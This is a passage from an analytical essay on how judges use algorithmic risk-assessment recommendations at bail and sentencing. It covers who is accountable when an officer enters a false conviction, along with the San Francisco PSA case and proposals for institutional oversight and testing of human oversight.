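A remaining problem is that some judges may have been hearing the risk level for the first time after the reform, because officers did not have to mention it before. Albright estimated how often judges had already been hearing it by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The low-risk label raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it. If judges always reacted the same way when they heard the label, they heard it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the reform.

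The other 20% contaminate the estimate. Let R be the effect of the recommendation and L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points. The measured difference is then

6.2 = R + 0.2L.

L is at least zero if a better label never makes judges harsher, and at most about 8.1 points, because 80% of it has to fit within the 6.5-point gap that existed before the reform. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient bail of roughly 30–40%.

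That range is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for not knowing L but treats the other estimates as exact, and the ones from before the reform rest on less than three months of data. Albright also has a simpler check, which looks at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Judges probably learned little about these people from the "low risk" label or the recommendation, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

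### Is it really about blame?

Albright explains the effect with a model of what a judge stands to lose. Let p be the chance that a defendant granted lenient bail misses court or is rearrested, and m the blame the judge would then face. Let q be the chance that a defendant who has to pay money bail can't, and stays in jail, and d the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The model assumes that nobody blames a judge for misconduct after a harsh decision. The judge will demand money when

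qd < pm, or p > qd/m.

Suppose q is 0.4, d is 1 and m is 4. The judge demands money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation halves the blame for a lenient mistake, m falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 20%. Defendants with a risk between 10% and 20% now get lenient bail, although the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

Judges who already knew the risk level still reacted to the recommendations, which counts against the explanation that recommendations work only by informing judges about risk. But this doesn't show that they were thinking about blame. A judge might follow a new recommendation from the legislature because judges are supposed to take legislation seriously. In another version of the abstract, Albright claims only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which is consistent with this explanation.

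Another possible explanation is that judges had to give a reason when they departed from the recommendation. A few spoken words were enough, but even that small burden may have mattered, because the whole call lasted only minutes and agreeing required no reason. Kentucky introduced the recommendation and this requirement together, so even a perfect estimate of their combined effect could not show how much each contributed. A state that recommended lenient bail but let judges depart without giving a reason would provide the comparison needed to separate the two effects.

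The misdemeanour cases fit the blame theory only loosely. These defendants were the least likely to embarrass anyone, yet judges had still demanded money from a third of them, which looks more like habit than fear of blame. The fading that Stevenson found is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Novelty explains it better, because the protection from blame that a statute gives judges does not weaken over time. However, judges may have discovered that the public blamed them anyway.

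There is some direct evidence that judges think about blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Scrutiny evidently changed the judges' decisions without improving their use of the algorithm. But a judge who becomes harsher before an election will also agree with more recommendations to detain. Using the algorithm as cover against blame would be the better explanation if the same judges also followed more recommendations to release in those weeks.

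Albright's evidence about blame is anecdotal. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill. The office acknowledged that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment, and Albright counts this among the reasons for the backlash. In New York City, judges reportedly told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The New York example is of limited use because a judge compelled by law has no decision to answer for, whereas Kentucky's judges could refuse.

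Albright cites evidence from outside the courts, a study by David Hausman of US immigration detention. It found that officials released about half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, however, so the loss of the recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

On balance, Albright shows convincingly that the advice has an effect separate from the score's. Protection from blame is a plausible reason, and the elections study gives it some support, but judges who followed the advice out of obedience or convenience would produce much the same figures.

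If recommendations do shield judges from blame, that isn't necessarily bad. A judge who fears headlines will jail too many people, and a recommendation that makes leniency safer for the judge could correct for that. In Kentucky, the legislature set the threshold, so some of the responsibility moved to people whom voters can punish. In the bail example, the court administration chose the score at which the software recommends detention, and hardly anyone outside the court knows who made that choice. A judge who blames the recommendation there shifts responsibility to someone who can't be voted out and whose choice isn't reviewed by an appeal court.

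### Software that checks the judge

In China, courts also use software to check what judges do. Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, trace this to a campaign to make judgments more consistent. Superiors used to review draft rulings, but this proved impractical and undermined the judge who had heard the case. Now software sends the judge similar cases before the decision and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if the proposed outcome differs significantly from past ones. A district in Suzhou has also tried a one-click system that drafts the grounds of a criminal judgment, including the sentence.

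In 2020 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued opinions on searching for similar cases. They require a judge to search when the law on a point is unsettled, when the case is going to a meeting of specialist judges or to the adjudication committee (a body of senior judges that can decide difficult cases), or when a court president or division head asks for it. The judge then explains the results to the panel hearing the case, or in a report for the file. The parties have a weaker claim to an explanation. If they rely on a "guiding case", one of the precedents the Supreme People's Court has selected for other courts to follow, the judge must respond in the judgment itself, but the judge may respond less formally to any other similar case.

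Under the court's 2017 rules for its own judges, a panel whose ruling matches the court's earlier ones can issue it after explaining this in its deliberations. A panel that wants to change the court's approach must take the matter to a meeting of specialist judges and then to the adjudication committee. The extra steps make sense because a supreme court that contradicts itself leaves lower courts without guidance. But they also give a judge with a full docket a reason to follow the earlier rulings, since a ruling that does so can be issued the same day.

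Under the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on AI, the technology may not decide in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes, and its output is only for reference. Judges can decline to use it or stop at any time, and they remain responsible for their rulings. The opinions also encourage courts to develop warnings about deviating judgments as a tool of judicial management. Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 opinions impose the broad duty that press reports claimed in 2022, under which Chinese judges had to consult AI in every case and justify in writing any rejection of its advice. A local court could still ask for more than the opinions do.

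The warning's effect therefore depends on who sees it. If only the judge does, it is a research aid, useful when the judge has overlooked a line of cases. Showing it to the court president as well restores the supervision by superiors that the software was supposed to replace. Judges in China also have more at stake than judges in the United States. Since 2015, they have been responsible for life for the quality of their cases, and they can face sanctions for deliberate violations or for gross negligence with serious consequences. A ruling that resembles many earlier ones is easier to defend against a charge of negligence than one that triggered a warning.

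An unusual judgment can be correct. Software that flags the 5% of sentences furthest from the norm will flag that many even in a court that never makes a mistake. It can also flag a judge's correction of an error. In the bail example, such software would compare the man with other burglary suspects who have a violent conviction, nearly all of whom went to jail. A judge who believes his denial and releases him would then appear to have departed from the norm, while one who accepts the false entry and detains him would not.

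### Who has to explain a departure

American rules contain milder versions of the same imbalance. Under New Jersey's bail reform law, in force since 2017, a judge who sets release conditions contrary to the risk assessment's recommendation must explain the departure in the release document. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons whatever the tool recommended, so that duty depends on how serious the decision is.

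Federal sentencing guidelines, which predate these tools, give a range of months based on the offence and the criminal record. Albright sees a similar idea behind algorithmic recommendations. A federal judge must state reasons for every sentence, but a sentence outside the range requires specific reasons in writing.

| Rule | If the judge follows | If the judge departs | Who receives the explanation |
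|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, low or moderate risk, from 2011 | Nothing | A few spoken words | The pretrial officer on the telephone |
| New Jersey, conditions of release | No explanation of the agreement | A written explanation | The parties and any appeal court |
| US federal sentencing guidelines | Reasons, stated in court | Specific reasons, also in writing | The parties, any appeal court and the sentencing commission |
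| China's Supreme People's Court, own rulings | An explanation to the panel | A meeting of specialist judges, then the adjudication committee | Colleagues and superiors |

Who receives a judge's explanation for departing from the recommendation matters as much as how much work it takes. When the judge explains the departure to the parties, the losing side can challenge the reason on appeal, and a defendant can point out that it rests on a false fact. An explanation to superiors gives the defendant no such chance, and it lets the people who influence the judge's career see who has been disagreeing with the system. In Kentucky, the judge explained the departure to an officer on the telephone, who could neither appeal nor contest the facts, so the explanation took little effort but was also of little use to anyone.

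Wisconsin's rule after *Loomis* is the exception. It makes a COMPAS score slightly more trouble to use than to ignore. Judges who use the score at sentencing have to name the other factors that support the sentence, while those who ignore it don't have to explain why.

### The price of an override

A simple calculation shows how these duties affect a judge who is supposed to correct the tool. Suppose the judge thinks there is a probability π that the recommendation is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation brings blame F. Overriding a right one brings blame O, and any override costs an effort e to explain. A judge who wants to keep these costs low will override only if

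πF > (1 − π)O + e, or π > (O + e)/(F + O).

If a judge would get 10 units of blame for either wrongly following the tool or wrongly overriding it, and explaining an override is no burden, the judge overrides whenever the tool is more likely wrong than right. This is the correct rule if the two mistakes are equally harmful. If explaining an override is as unwelcome as 2 units of blame, the judge has to be 60% sure that the tool is wrong. If the recommendation also gives cover, so that wrongly following it brings only 5 units of blame, the judge has to be 80% sure. Such a judge will follow the tool in many cases while believing that it is probably wrong.

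The numbers are invented, and real judges don't do this calculation. Many care more about the right result than about blame. But whatever the numbers, any burden that falls only on departures raises the confidence a judge needs before departing. The errors that go uncorrected are the ones a judge suspects but can't prove in the time available. The false conviction is one of these. The man says that no court ever convicted him, and the judge half believes him, but the official record contradicts him. The judge can detain him without having to explain why and, if the record turns out to be false, can say that everyone relied on it.

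Requiring judges to explain their overrides may nevertheless improve the results. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If a duty to explain had made those judges override less, more of their decisions would have been right. The duty would screen overrides well if judges gave up their weakest ones first. But most of these judges chose no better than at random, so their confidence is a poor guide to which overrides are worth keeping. The duty would also burden the few judges who correct the algorithm well.

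## Whether unclear roles weaken accountability

Suppose the judge in the bail example detains the man, and three weeks later his lawyer opens the old court file and finds that the prosecutor dropped the robbery charge. The man goes home and asks who is to blame for the three weeks. There is an argument that unclear roles make this hard to answer:

1. Holding someone to account for a failure requires a standard for how well they should have performed.
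2. The standard depends on the person's role.
3. If nobody has stated the role, or the person has several, more than one standard applies, and the standards can conflict.
4. If they conflict, a person who failed under one standard can find an excuse in another, or people can blame someone who could not have prevented the failure.
5. Therefore, unclear roles can weaken accountability.

The conclusion needs the word "can", because premises 3 and 4 are about what may happen, not how often it does.

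### Four defences of one mistake

Under premise 1, the man needs to know several things that the court has not written down: how carefully the officer should have read the entry, how far the judge should have examined the basis for the report, how often the administration should have checked completed forms, and what the vendor should have built to make a false answer visible.

Premise 2 is easiest to see with the officer. One misread entry in several hundred may be good work for someone who only enters data, but it is a failure for someone who vouches for every answer. Each of the four has a defence that is honest and correct for one role, and each failed in another:

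| Person | Defence | Role the defence assumes | Role in which the person failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | "I finished every form before the hearings began." | Entering data | Vouching for the answers |
| Judge | "I ruled on the official record and gave my reasons." | Deciding the case | Correcting the tool's errors |
| Court administration | "We bought a tested tool and left each case to the judge." | Supplying the court with software | Monitoring how it works |
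| Vendor | "The software added up the points correctly." | Supplying a calculation | Helping people notice a wrong answer |

Premise 3 needs some care, because having two roles is not a problem for someone who can perform both. An officer with an hour for each form could be both prompt and thorough. The standards conflict when opening the old file would make the next defendant's form late, and nobody has told the officer whether promptness or thoroughness matters more.

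The blame in premise 4 will probably fall on the judge, whose name is on the order. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists the power to affect the result, the self-control to use that power, and access to the relevant knowledge among the conditions for effective oversight. The judge had the power to release the man but did not know that the entry was false. Only the officer could have had both the power and the knowledge, but with forty forms to finish that morning, the officer may have had no real chance to reread anything.

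### A missing jail term in San Francisco

A similar mistake in San Francisco led to a release instead of a detention. In July 2017 a judge there followed a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and released Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old whom police had arrested for gun possession while he was on probation. Prosecutors later charged Mims and another person with murdering Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer who was shot dead five days after the release. Both pleaded not guilty.

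The Pretrial Diversion Project, a nonprofit that scored defendants for the sheriff, had failed to count an earlier jail term. According to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*, Mims should have had eight points instead of six, which would have meant a recommendation against release. The people involved then gave different accounts of what had gone wrong:

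- The head of the nonprofit admitted the error and promised to retrain her staff, as KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) reports. She also told KTVU that the scores "do not stand alone", because the court receives the criminal history too.
- The district attorney's spokesman blamed the nonprofit's miscalculation. At the hearing, however, the prosecutor had told the judge that the assessment seemed to take account of everything in his file.
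- The foundation that created the PSA accused the bail industry of exploiting the case.
- The court declined to comment. Its agreement with the foundation barred it from disclosing information about the tool, according to TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*.
- French's sister, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Victim's Sister Blames Judge for Releasing Suspect*, held the judge as responsible as the killers.

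Local officials, including the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney, wrote the rules that turned the score into a recommendation, according to Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*. The foundation did not write them. The district attorney's office had therefore helped write the rules. It also vouched for the score in court and later blamed the agency that calculated it.

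The case supports premise 4 only in part. The nonprofit's role was clear enough for it to admit the mistake within weeks, and people who are criticized often blame each other even when everyone's job is clear. But nobody seems to have had the job of comparing the score with the criminal history before the hearing, although the nonprofit, the prosecutor and the judge could all have done it.

### The judge answers for the judgment anyway

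Premise 1 is false for some kinds of accountability. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product however careful it was, and a minister may resign over a mistake by an official the minister never met. Similarly, a judge could be answerable for an order because it is the judge's own, whether or not the officer was careless or the hearing was too short.

Holding the judge responsible for the order has advantages. A person affected by it always knows whose order to challenge, and the judge cannot blame the software. If responsibility were divided by role instead, that person might have to argue with several people, each of whom says the task was someone else's job.

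The objection is right about the order, since the man needs no theory of roles to have it overturned. But he also asked who was to blame for the three weeks, and a judge who accepts the blame can do little for him or for the next defendant. Responsibility without fault works best when the responsible party can pay for the harm or change whatever caused it. A manufacturer that keeps paying for defective products has a reason to improve them and the means to do so. American judges are mostly immune from damages, and the bail judge neither manages the officers nor chooses the software, so accepting blame gives the judge a reason to improve the process but not the means.

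Making one person answer for other people's work can also make it harder to question those who know what happened. In May 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) announced that it would stop working with the nonprofit, now known as SF Pretrial. It complained, among other things, that the chief executive signed every progress report, so judges could not question the staff who knew the defendants. Some reports had wrongly stated that people were failing to check in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that naming a manager as responsible does not create real human responsibility for a system if the manager neither understands the system nor can change it.

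### Where the human enters the calculation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* gives the objection some support. It finds that an outcome is easier to trace to a person who acts once, at the end. The paper models the software as an oracle machine, an imaginary computer from the theory of computation that can pause, query an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. In this model the human is the oracle, and their answers may be wrong or inconsistent.

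A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. Asking a judge to confirm the date before printing a recommendation would not count. Neither does the power to stop the machine. The paper distinguishes three arrangements by the number of real queries:

| Arrangement | Real queries | Possible example in a court |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None. The human can only let the process finish or stop it. | A clerk can halt a batch of automatic notices but cannot change one |
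| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final result | A judge reads a recommendation and rules |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no fixed limit | A judge reworks a ruling with a chatbot |

In the theory of computation, these correspond to a function that the machine computes alone, a "many-one reduction" and a "Turing reduction".

An arrangement can change from one type to another in practice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated credit scoring by the German company SCHUFA as an automated decision in itself, because banks relied so heavily on the scores. A judge who detains everyone above a certain score has likewise turned an endpoint action into trivial monitoring.

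The paper also sorts failures into five categories. Four of them fit the false conviction:

- The machine's components can fail, but here the software calculated correctly.
- The process can fail, as when a hearing lasts a few minutes and nobody has to compare the form with the old file.
- The interface can fail. The report shows "prior violent conviction: yes" without the entry behind it.
- The human can fail, as the officer did by misreading the entry.
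- Outside circumstances can cause a failure, for example if the court has no money for a second search.

The paper classes "unclear roles" as a design failure that matters more when human and machine interact repeatedly. Its categories come from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, so they indicate what can go wrong but not how often. Developers in those consultations repeatedly defended their products with claims such as "This problem would be human error, and not a problem in our technology".

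The paper argues that the number of queries creates a trade-off between responsibility and explanation. Each real query makes the software reveal something about what it is doing, so many queries divide one large black box into several small ones and make the result easier to explain. But each answer also changes what the software does next, and each question can change how the human sees the case, making it harder to tell which answer produced the result. With a single query at the end, the human's contribution is obvious, but everything before it stays hidden.

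The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. It gives no formal definition of responsibility or explanation that could support a proof, and a points-based risk score is a counterexample. Anyone can change the officer's "yes" to "no", rerun the calculation and see what difference the answer made. The claim is more convincing for language models, which may produce different drafts from the same instructions.

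The clear attribution at the endpoint also depends on where the analysis starts. If it starts with the finished score, the officer is left out and the judge is the only human who affects the result. If it starts with the criminal record, the officer's answers also count as real queries, and the bail court is no longer a simple case of endpoint action.

The paper warns against making the last human involved a scapegoat. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car warned its human operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The operator was hardly blameless, having allegedly been watching a phone, but was held legally liable while the company was not. For cases where nobody can establish who caused the harm, the paper suggests learning from British asbestos cases, in which employers who had materially increased a worker's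 risk shared the liability. That approach might suit a ruling written with a chatbot, but it is unnecessary for the false conviction, because anyone who opens the file can see the officer's mistake.

### Whose goals an overseer serves

Many judges would call an open-ended role a safeguard, although Premise 3 treats it as a source of trouble. Nobody can list in advance every fact that should matter at a bail hearing. An administration that defined exactly what a judge should do with a score would come close to telling the judge how to rule. Several standards apply to judges because several things matter, and a judge's job is to weigh them.

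Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe how this freedom can undermine an algorithm's purpose. They distinguish a strategic decision-maker, who introduces an algorithm to achieve a goal, from a practical decision-maker, who sees its recommendations and decides each case. In their example, an employment service wants to reduce unemployment and perhaps to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications. Caseworkers who do not know about the second goal may give training only to the people most likely to find work, which would defeat that goal even if the caseworkers meant well and the predictions were excellent.

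If caseworkers can override any number of an algorithm's recommendations, the people who chose the algorithm do not control which goals it serves. Even if caseworkers can override only a small share, the people choosing the algorithm can pick the wrong one if they don't account for those overrides.

Suppose a county wants 20 of every 100 defendants detained. Tool A recommends detaining 20 and tool B recommends 25. If the judges override five recommendations in every 100, always to release someone, tool A leads to 15 detentions and tool B meets the target of 20. If the county did not know which way the judges would override, tool A would be the safer choice, because five overrides in either direction would leave it at most five detentions from the target, while tool B could end up ten away. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing a tool by its worst case in this way when nobody can predict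 the overrides.

They also ran an experiment on a standard dataset of 506 Boston house prices. A formula classified each price as above or below the median, with penalties for results that depended on the share of Black residents or on the property tax rate. A wide range of other penalties would have produced the same classifications in at least 99% of cases. So an overseer who changes one decision in a hundred could be following quite different priorities from the intended ones, and an outsider could not tell from the decisions alone.

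In another test, correcting some of the classifications to match the true prices raised accuracy from 45% to 55% but made the results depend more on the share of Black residents. The test only illustrates the problem, because the overseers were formulas and the starting accuracy of 45% was worse than tossing a coin, given that about half of the prices are above the median.

Tschiatschek and colleagues call the human's position "blurry". They want clear limits on it and a review of the reasons when someone often departs from the algorithm's recommendations. This is reasonable for caseworkers, but a judge does not act on behalf of whoever bought the software. An administration therefore cannot complain that judges frustrate its goals unless those goals are part of the law.

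The discretion objection therefore holds for anything the judge has to weigh, such as the man's steady job or how far to trust his score. It fails for the false conviction, because whether a court convicted him is not a matter of discretion. Requiring an officer to open the file behind every recorded conviction would take no freedom away from the judge.

### What appeals can correct

Appeal courts already review decisions and replace those that are wrong, without asking who was supposed to prevent the error. One appeal can also correct thousands of later decisions, which clearer job descriptions are unlikely to do.

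On 30 April 2026 the California Supreme Court decided *In re Kowalczyk*. According to the San Francisco Public Defender's Office (2026), the ruling confirmed that courts may not jail people simply because they cannot afford bail. It also stopped courts from using unaffordable bail to hold people accused of misdemeanours, or of felonies that are neither violent nor sexual. By June a county court had revised its bail rules to reflect the decision, Coates (2026) told local agencies in *2026 Bail Schedule*. In September a San Francisco judge told a defendant that before *Kowalczyk* he would have stayed in custody, the news site Mission Local (2026) reports. That week the city's jail population fell below 1,000 for the first time in years.

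This objection fully succeeds where judges have been applying the wrong legal test. It is weaker where someone has misread a record, because appeal judges normally work from the same inaccurate file. *Kowalczyk* may make such errors matter more. The San Francisco judge said that she now had to find a risk of "serious harm to others" before detaining someone, and a violent conviction recorded in error would support that finding. Appeals also take time, and in the Mims case the killing came only five days after the release.

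### Measuring whether the human works

Unclear roles also make oversight hard to evaluate. A court can't tell whether a person improves a system unless it knows what the person is there to do, because that determines what counts as an improvement. Nobody can test the promise of a human in the loop if the organisation doesn't specify what the human does, a practice that *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises.

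*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises three principles proposed by Green and colleagues: people who use an algorithm should predict more accurately with it than alone, judge correctly when to rely on it, and use it without bias. A judge who always follows a fairly good tool may satisfy the first principle and fail the second. Whether that judge is doing well depends on whether the court wanted better predictions or someone to catch the tool's mistakes.

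When a supervisor's role is not stated, evaluators may check only that a human is present and has the right powers. The checks proposed in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) include confirming that a person can take control and that the organisation has documented its oversight. The court in the bail example could pass both. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests will range from such checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure how well people detect problems and intervene. Measuring this is better than checking for an approval button, but it assumes that the human's role is to catch errors. A judge whose role is to give the defendant a fair hearing could perform it well without detecting any errors.

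In San Francisco, the sheriff's staff checked 22 PSAs and found them 98% accurate, against a goal of 85%. San Francisco Superior Court objects in its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) that 22 is far too few, since SF Pretrial completed 8,134 in 2025.

The 98% figure is also odd, because one faulty assessment among 22 would give 95%. The staff must have counted something smaller than a whole assessment. If they counted the nine answers on each, three or four of the 198 answers were wrong, and as many as four of the 22 assessments could have contained an error. On the same assumption, an agency could meet the 85% goal even if three-quarters of its assessments contained an error, because the chance of getting all nine answers right would be 0.85⁹, or about 23%. That standard might be tolerable for someone who only enters data, but it would be far too low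 for someone who vouches for a report that can send a person to jail.

However, parties can agree on a role and still measure its performance differently. Both sides accepted that SF Pretrial should help released defendants stay out of trouble. The sheriff's office put SF Pretrial's 2025 success rate at 94%, because it counted clients as failures only if they faced a new charge in court or a probation or parole violation. The court counted arrests and got 69.5%. In another Mission Local report (2026), SF Pretrial's chief executive attributed the difference to method and said that an arrest does not prove an offence. The court had also assumed that clients stayed under supervision until their cases ended, so it may have counted arrests made after supervision had ended.

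The court chose to give the nonprofit's work to the probation department. By late September, the nonprofit had stopped taking new clients, but its replacement was not ready (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready*).

Instead of defining roles, a court could compare outcomes with and without the tool, as the Dane County trial did. The comparison would show whether the whole arrangement worked. If it did not, the court would still have to find out whether to retrain the officers, lengthen the hearings or change the software.

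### If the tools change little

The remaining objection is that the conclusion matters little even if every premise is true. Researchers have mostly found that risk tools have modest effects on bail and sentencing. If a correct score changes little, a wrong one should change little too, and it would hardly matter who was supposed to notice the error.

A small average effect can still include serious harm to a few people. In Dane County, showing judges a recommendation for cash bail made them eight or nine percentage points more likely to impose it. Suppose a court completes 8,134 assessments a year, and one in twenty wrongly recommends cash bail. If judges reacted as in Dane County, these errors would change about 35 decisions a year (8,134 × 0.05 × 0.085), or 0.4% of all cases, which is too few for a trial of Dane County's size to detect. The error rate is invented, so the true number could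 be far lower or higher.

Nobody has shown that unclear roles cause great harm in bail courts, so the objection holds against anyone who claims they do. Even the 35 decisions would measure the effect of errors, only some of which clearer roles would prevent. The objection is weaker for summaries and drafts, because the reassuring studies are about risk scores. A court could test the effect of roles directly by telling a randomly chosen half of its officers that they vouch for every conviction they record, and then comparing the errors on the two groups' forms.

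## Ways to assign the roles

Telling pretrial officers that they vouch for every conviction they record would give one role to one group of people at almost no cost. Broader proposals would require more, and from different people. One would make the agency that wants the software justify it to the public first. Another would create bodies to oversee courtroom software, and a third would have lawmakers regulate the human and the machine as one system. The judiciary of England and Wales has published its own arrangement, which leaves much of the checking to the individual judge.

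### Proof before adoption

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and texts about particular risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who signs everything. Discretion helps only if people override the right recommendations, and most of the studies Green reviews found that they don't. The texts that call for meaningful involvement never define it, though they suggest that the person should understand the system, weigh all the relevant information and be free to disagree. Judges are already free to disagree, but understanding is hard to provide,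 because in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight, often without noticing.

Green also argues that these policies do harm by reassuring everyone. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose to use the system.

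Green concludes that if an agency would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. That conclusion seems too hasty for courts. No bail tool will ever have a field for every good reason to miss a court date, and a judge who hears that a defendant was in the hospital can consider what the tool leaves out. Before giving up the tool, a court can investigate whether judges use such facts well.

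The alternative, which Green calls institutional oversight, has two stages. First, the agency writes a justification for using the algorithm. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is a poor fit for the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human in charge. The agency must also give evidence that its proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. Second, the agency publishes the justification, which the public must review and approve before the agency can use the algorithm.

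In the bail example, the proposal would have put the burden on the court administration two years before the man's arrest. The administration would have had to specify what judges overseeing the tool were supposed to catch, and show that they could catch it in a hearing of a few minutes. For anyone worried about unclear roles, the proposal's main attraction is that it requires a court to decide what oversight is for before gathering evidence that it works.

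The evidence would be expensive, however. A common rule of thumb for a randomised trial is that each group needs about

16p(1 − p)/d²

people, where p is the usual rate of the outcome and d is the smallest change worth detecting. About 28% of defendants in the Dane County trial had new criminal activity. To detect a change of two percentage points, a court would need roughly 8,000 defendants in each group. The published analysis from Dane County had fewer than 1,900 in total, and a county with 2,000 cases a year would need eight years. Small courts would have to borrow evidence from elsewhere, although judges differ so much in how well they override that another county's results may not apply.

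Green's rule also favours a court's current practice, because judges who decide without a tool never have to prove that they decide well. The New York judges whose bail decisions tracked risk poorly would have had trouble proving that. A court without enough evidence either way could reasonably run a limited trial, but a strict reading of the proposal might forbid it.

Public approval has a clearer benefit. Green's scheme would have stopped the San Francisco court from using its tool under its actual agreement, which barred the court from disclosing information about the tool. But approval would also give voters a say in what judges see before a hearing, and voters mostly hear about releases that went wrong.

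### A standing body

*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (*Media Laws*, 2026) applies the idea of institutional oversight to courts. It examines whether judges have the capacities that the EU AI Act expects of an overseer and argues that responsibility should not rest with them alone. It proposes dedicated bodies that would combine "human design and human review practices".

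The article and Green use the same term for rather different work. Green's two stages come before adoption, whereas a standing body could still be monitoring the tool a year later, when an update makes its scores unreliable. Such a body could also employ people to collect old files from thirty courthouses and compare them with completed forms, which a court with two judges and a clerk could not do.

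The oversight body's weakness is its distance from the courtroom. If it reviewed a sample every quarter, it would find the false conviction long after the man had gone to jail, and it could not change the judge's ruling. Officers and judges might also check less carefully if they knew the body existed. Much would depend on who appointed it. A ministry would be a poor choice, for the same reasons that a ministry is a poor choice to assign oversight duties to judges. A body of judges might be slow to announce that their colleagues had relied on a faulty tool for months. Banks would keep judges involved in oversight without leaving it to the judge in the loop, which might at least bring the body closer to the courtroom.

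### Regulating the pair

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should give up what they call the "slap a human in it" strategy. They say a lawmaker should clarify what the human is for, consider the setting, and then regulate the human and the machine as one system. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successes, and group the lessons under the design of the technology, the people who use it and the organisation around them. They cite the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example to avoid. They disagree among themselves about whether humans or algorithms tend to decide better, and they take no side on which decisions to delegate.

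American rules in these fields are much more specific than a requirement for human oversight. Railway regulations require designers of train-control displays to guard against over-reliance. The system must give the operator active work and prompt feedback on what the automation is doing and why, and warn the operator in advance when they will have to act. Nuclear rules written after the Three Mile Island accident require a direct indication in the control room of whether relief valves are open, and instruments that show unambiguously when the core lacks cooling. The Food and Drug Administration advises makers of medical devices to watch at least 15 people from each group of users perform the critical tasks in realistic conditions.

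All three have a plausible equivalent in the bail court:

- The report could warn the judge when the recommendation depends on a single answer. "Without the prior violent conviction, the recommendation would be release" would tell a judge which entry to ask about.
- Next to the conviction, the report could state whether anyone had opened the court file behind it.
- Before buying the tool, the court could have 15 officers and 15 judges work through realistic files. If one user in ten misreads a screen, the chance that at least one of 15 does so in the test is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. A test of this size would reveal common confusions but could not measure rare mistakes.

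These duties fall on vendors and buyers, so nobody has to tell a judge how to rule. They would have given the judge a much better chance of noticing the false conviction. They help less with deciding how much risk justifies jail. A regulator can judge whether a display works on the railways because everyone agrees that trains should not collide, but people disagree about what a good bail decision is. A single county court may also lack the bargaining power to make a vendor redesign its report, so these rules would work better if a state or national authority imposed them. There is also no shared work to regulate where a court can give a whole task to either the judge or the software, as the proposal to divide their labour recommends.

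### What a test would miss

Whoever assigns a role needs a way to check whether its holder performs it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of tests for the EU AI Act, from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has had adequate training and been told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system while researchers measure how many bad outputs they detect and how accurately they override them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer.

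Courts could also recheck a sample of completed forms, or compare outcomes with and without the tool. Every method has a blind spot:

| Test | What a good result would show | What it could miss in the bail court |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The judge has had training and may override | The judge has no access to the old court file |
| Invented files with planted errors | The judge catches errors during a test | The judge misses them on a morning with 36 hearings |
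| Rechecking completed forms | Few false answers get through | The judge gives true answers too much weight |
| Live cases with and without the tool | Outcomes improve overall | A few people go to jail because of false entries |

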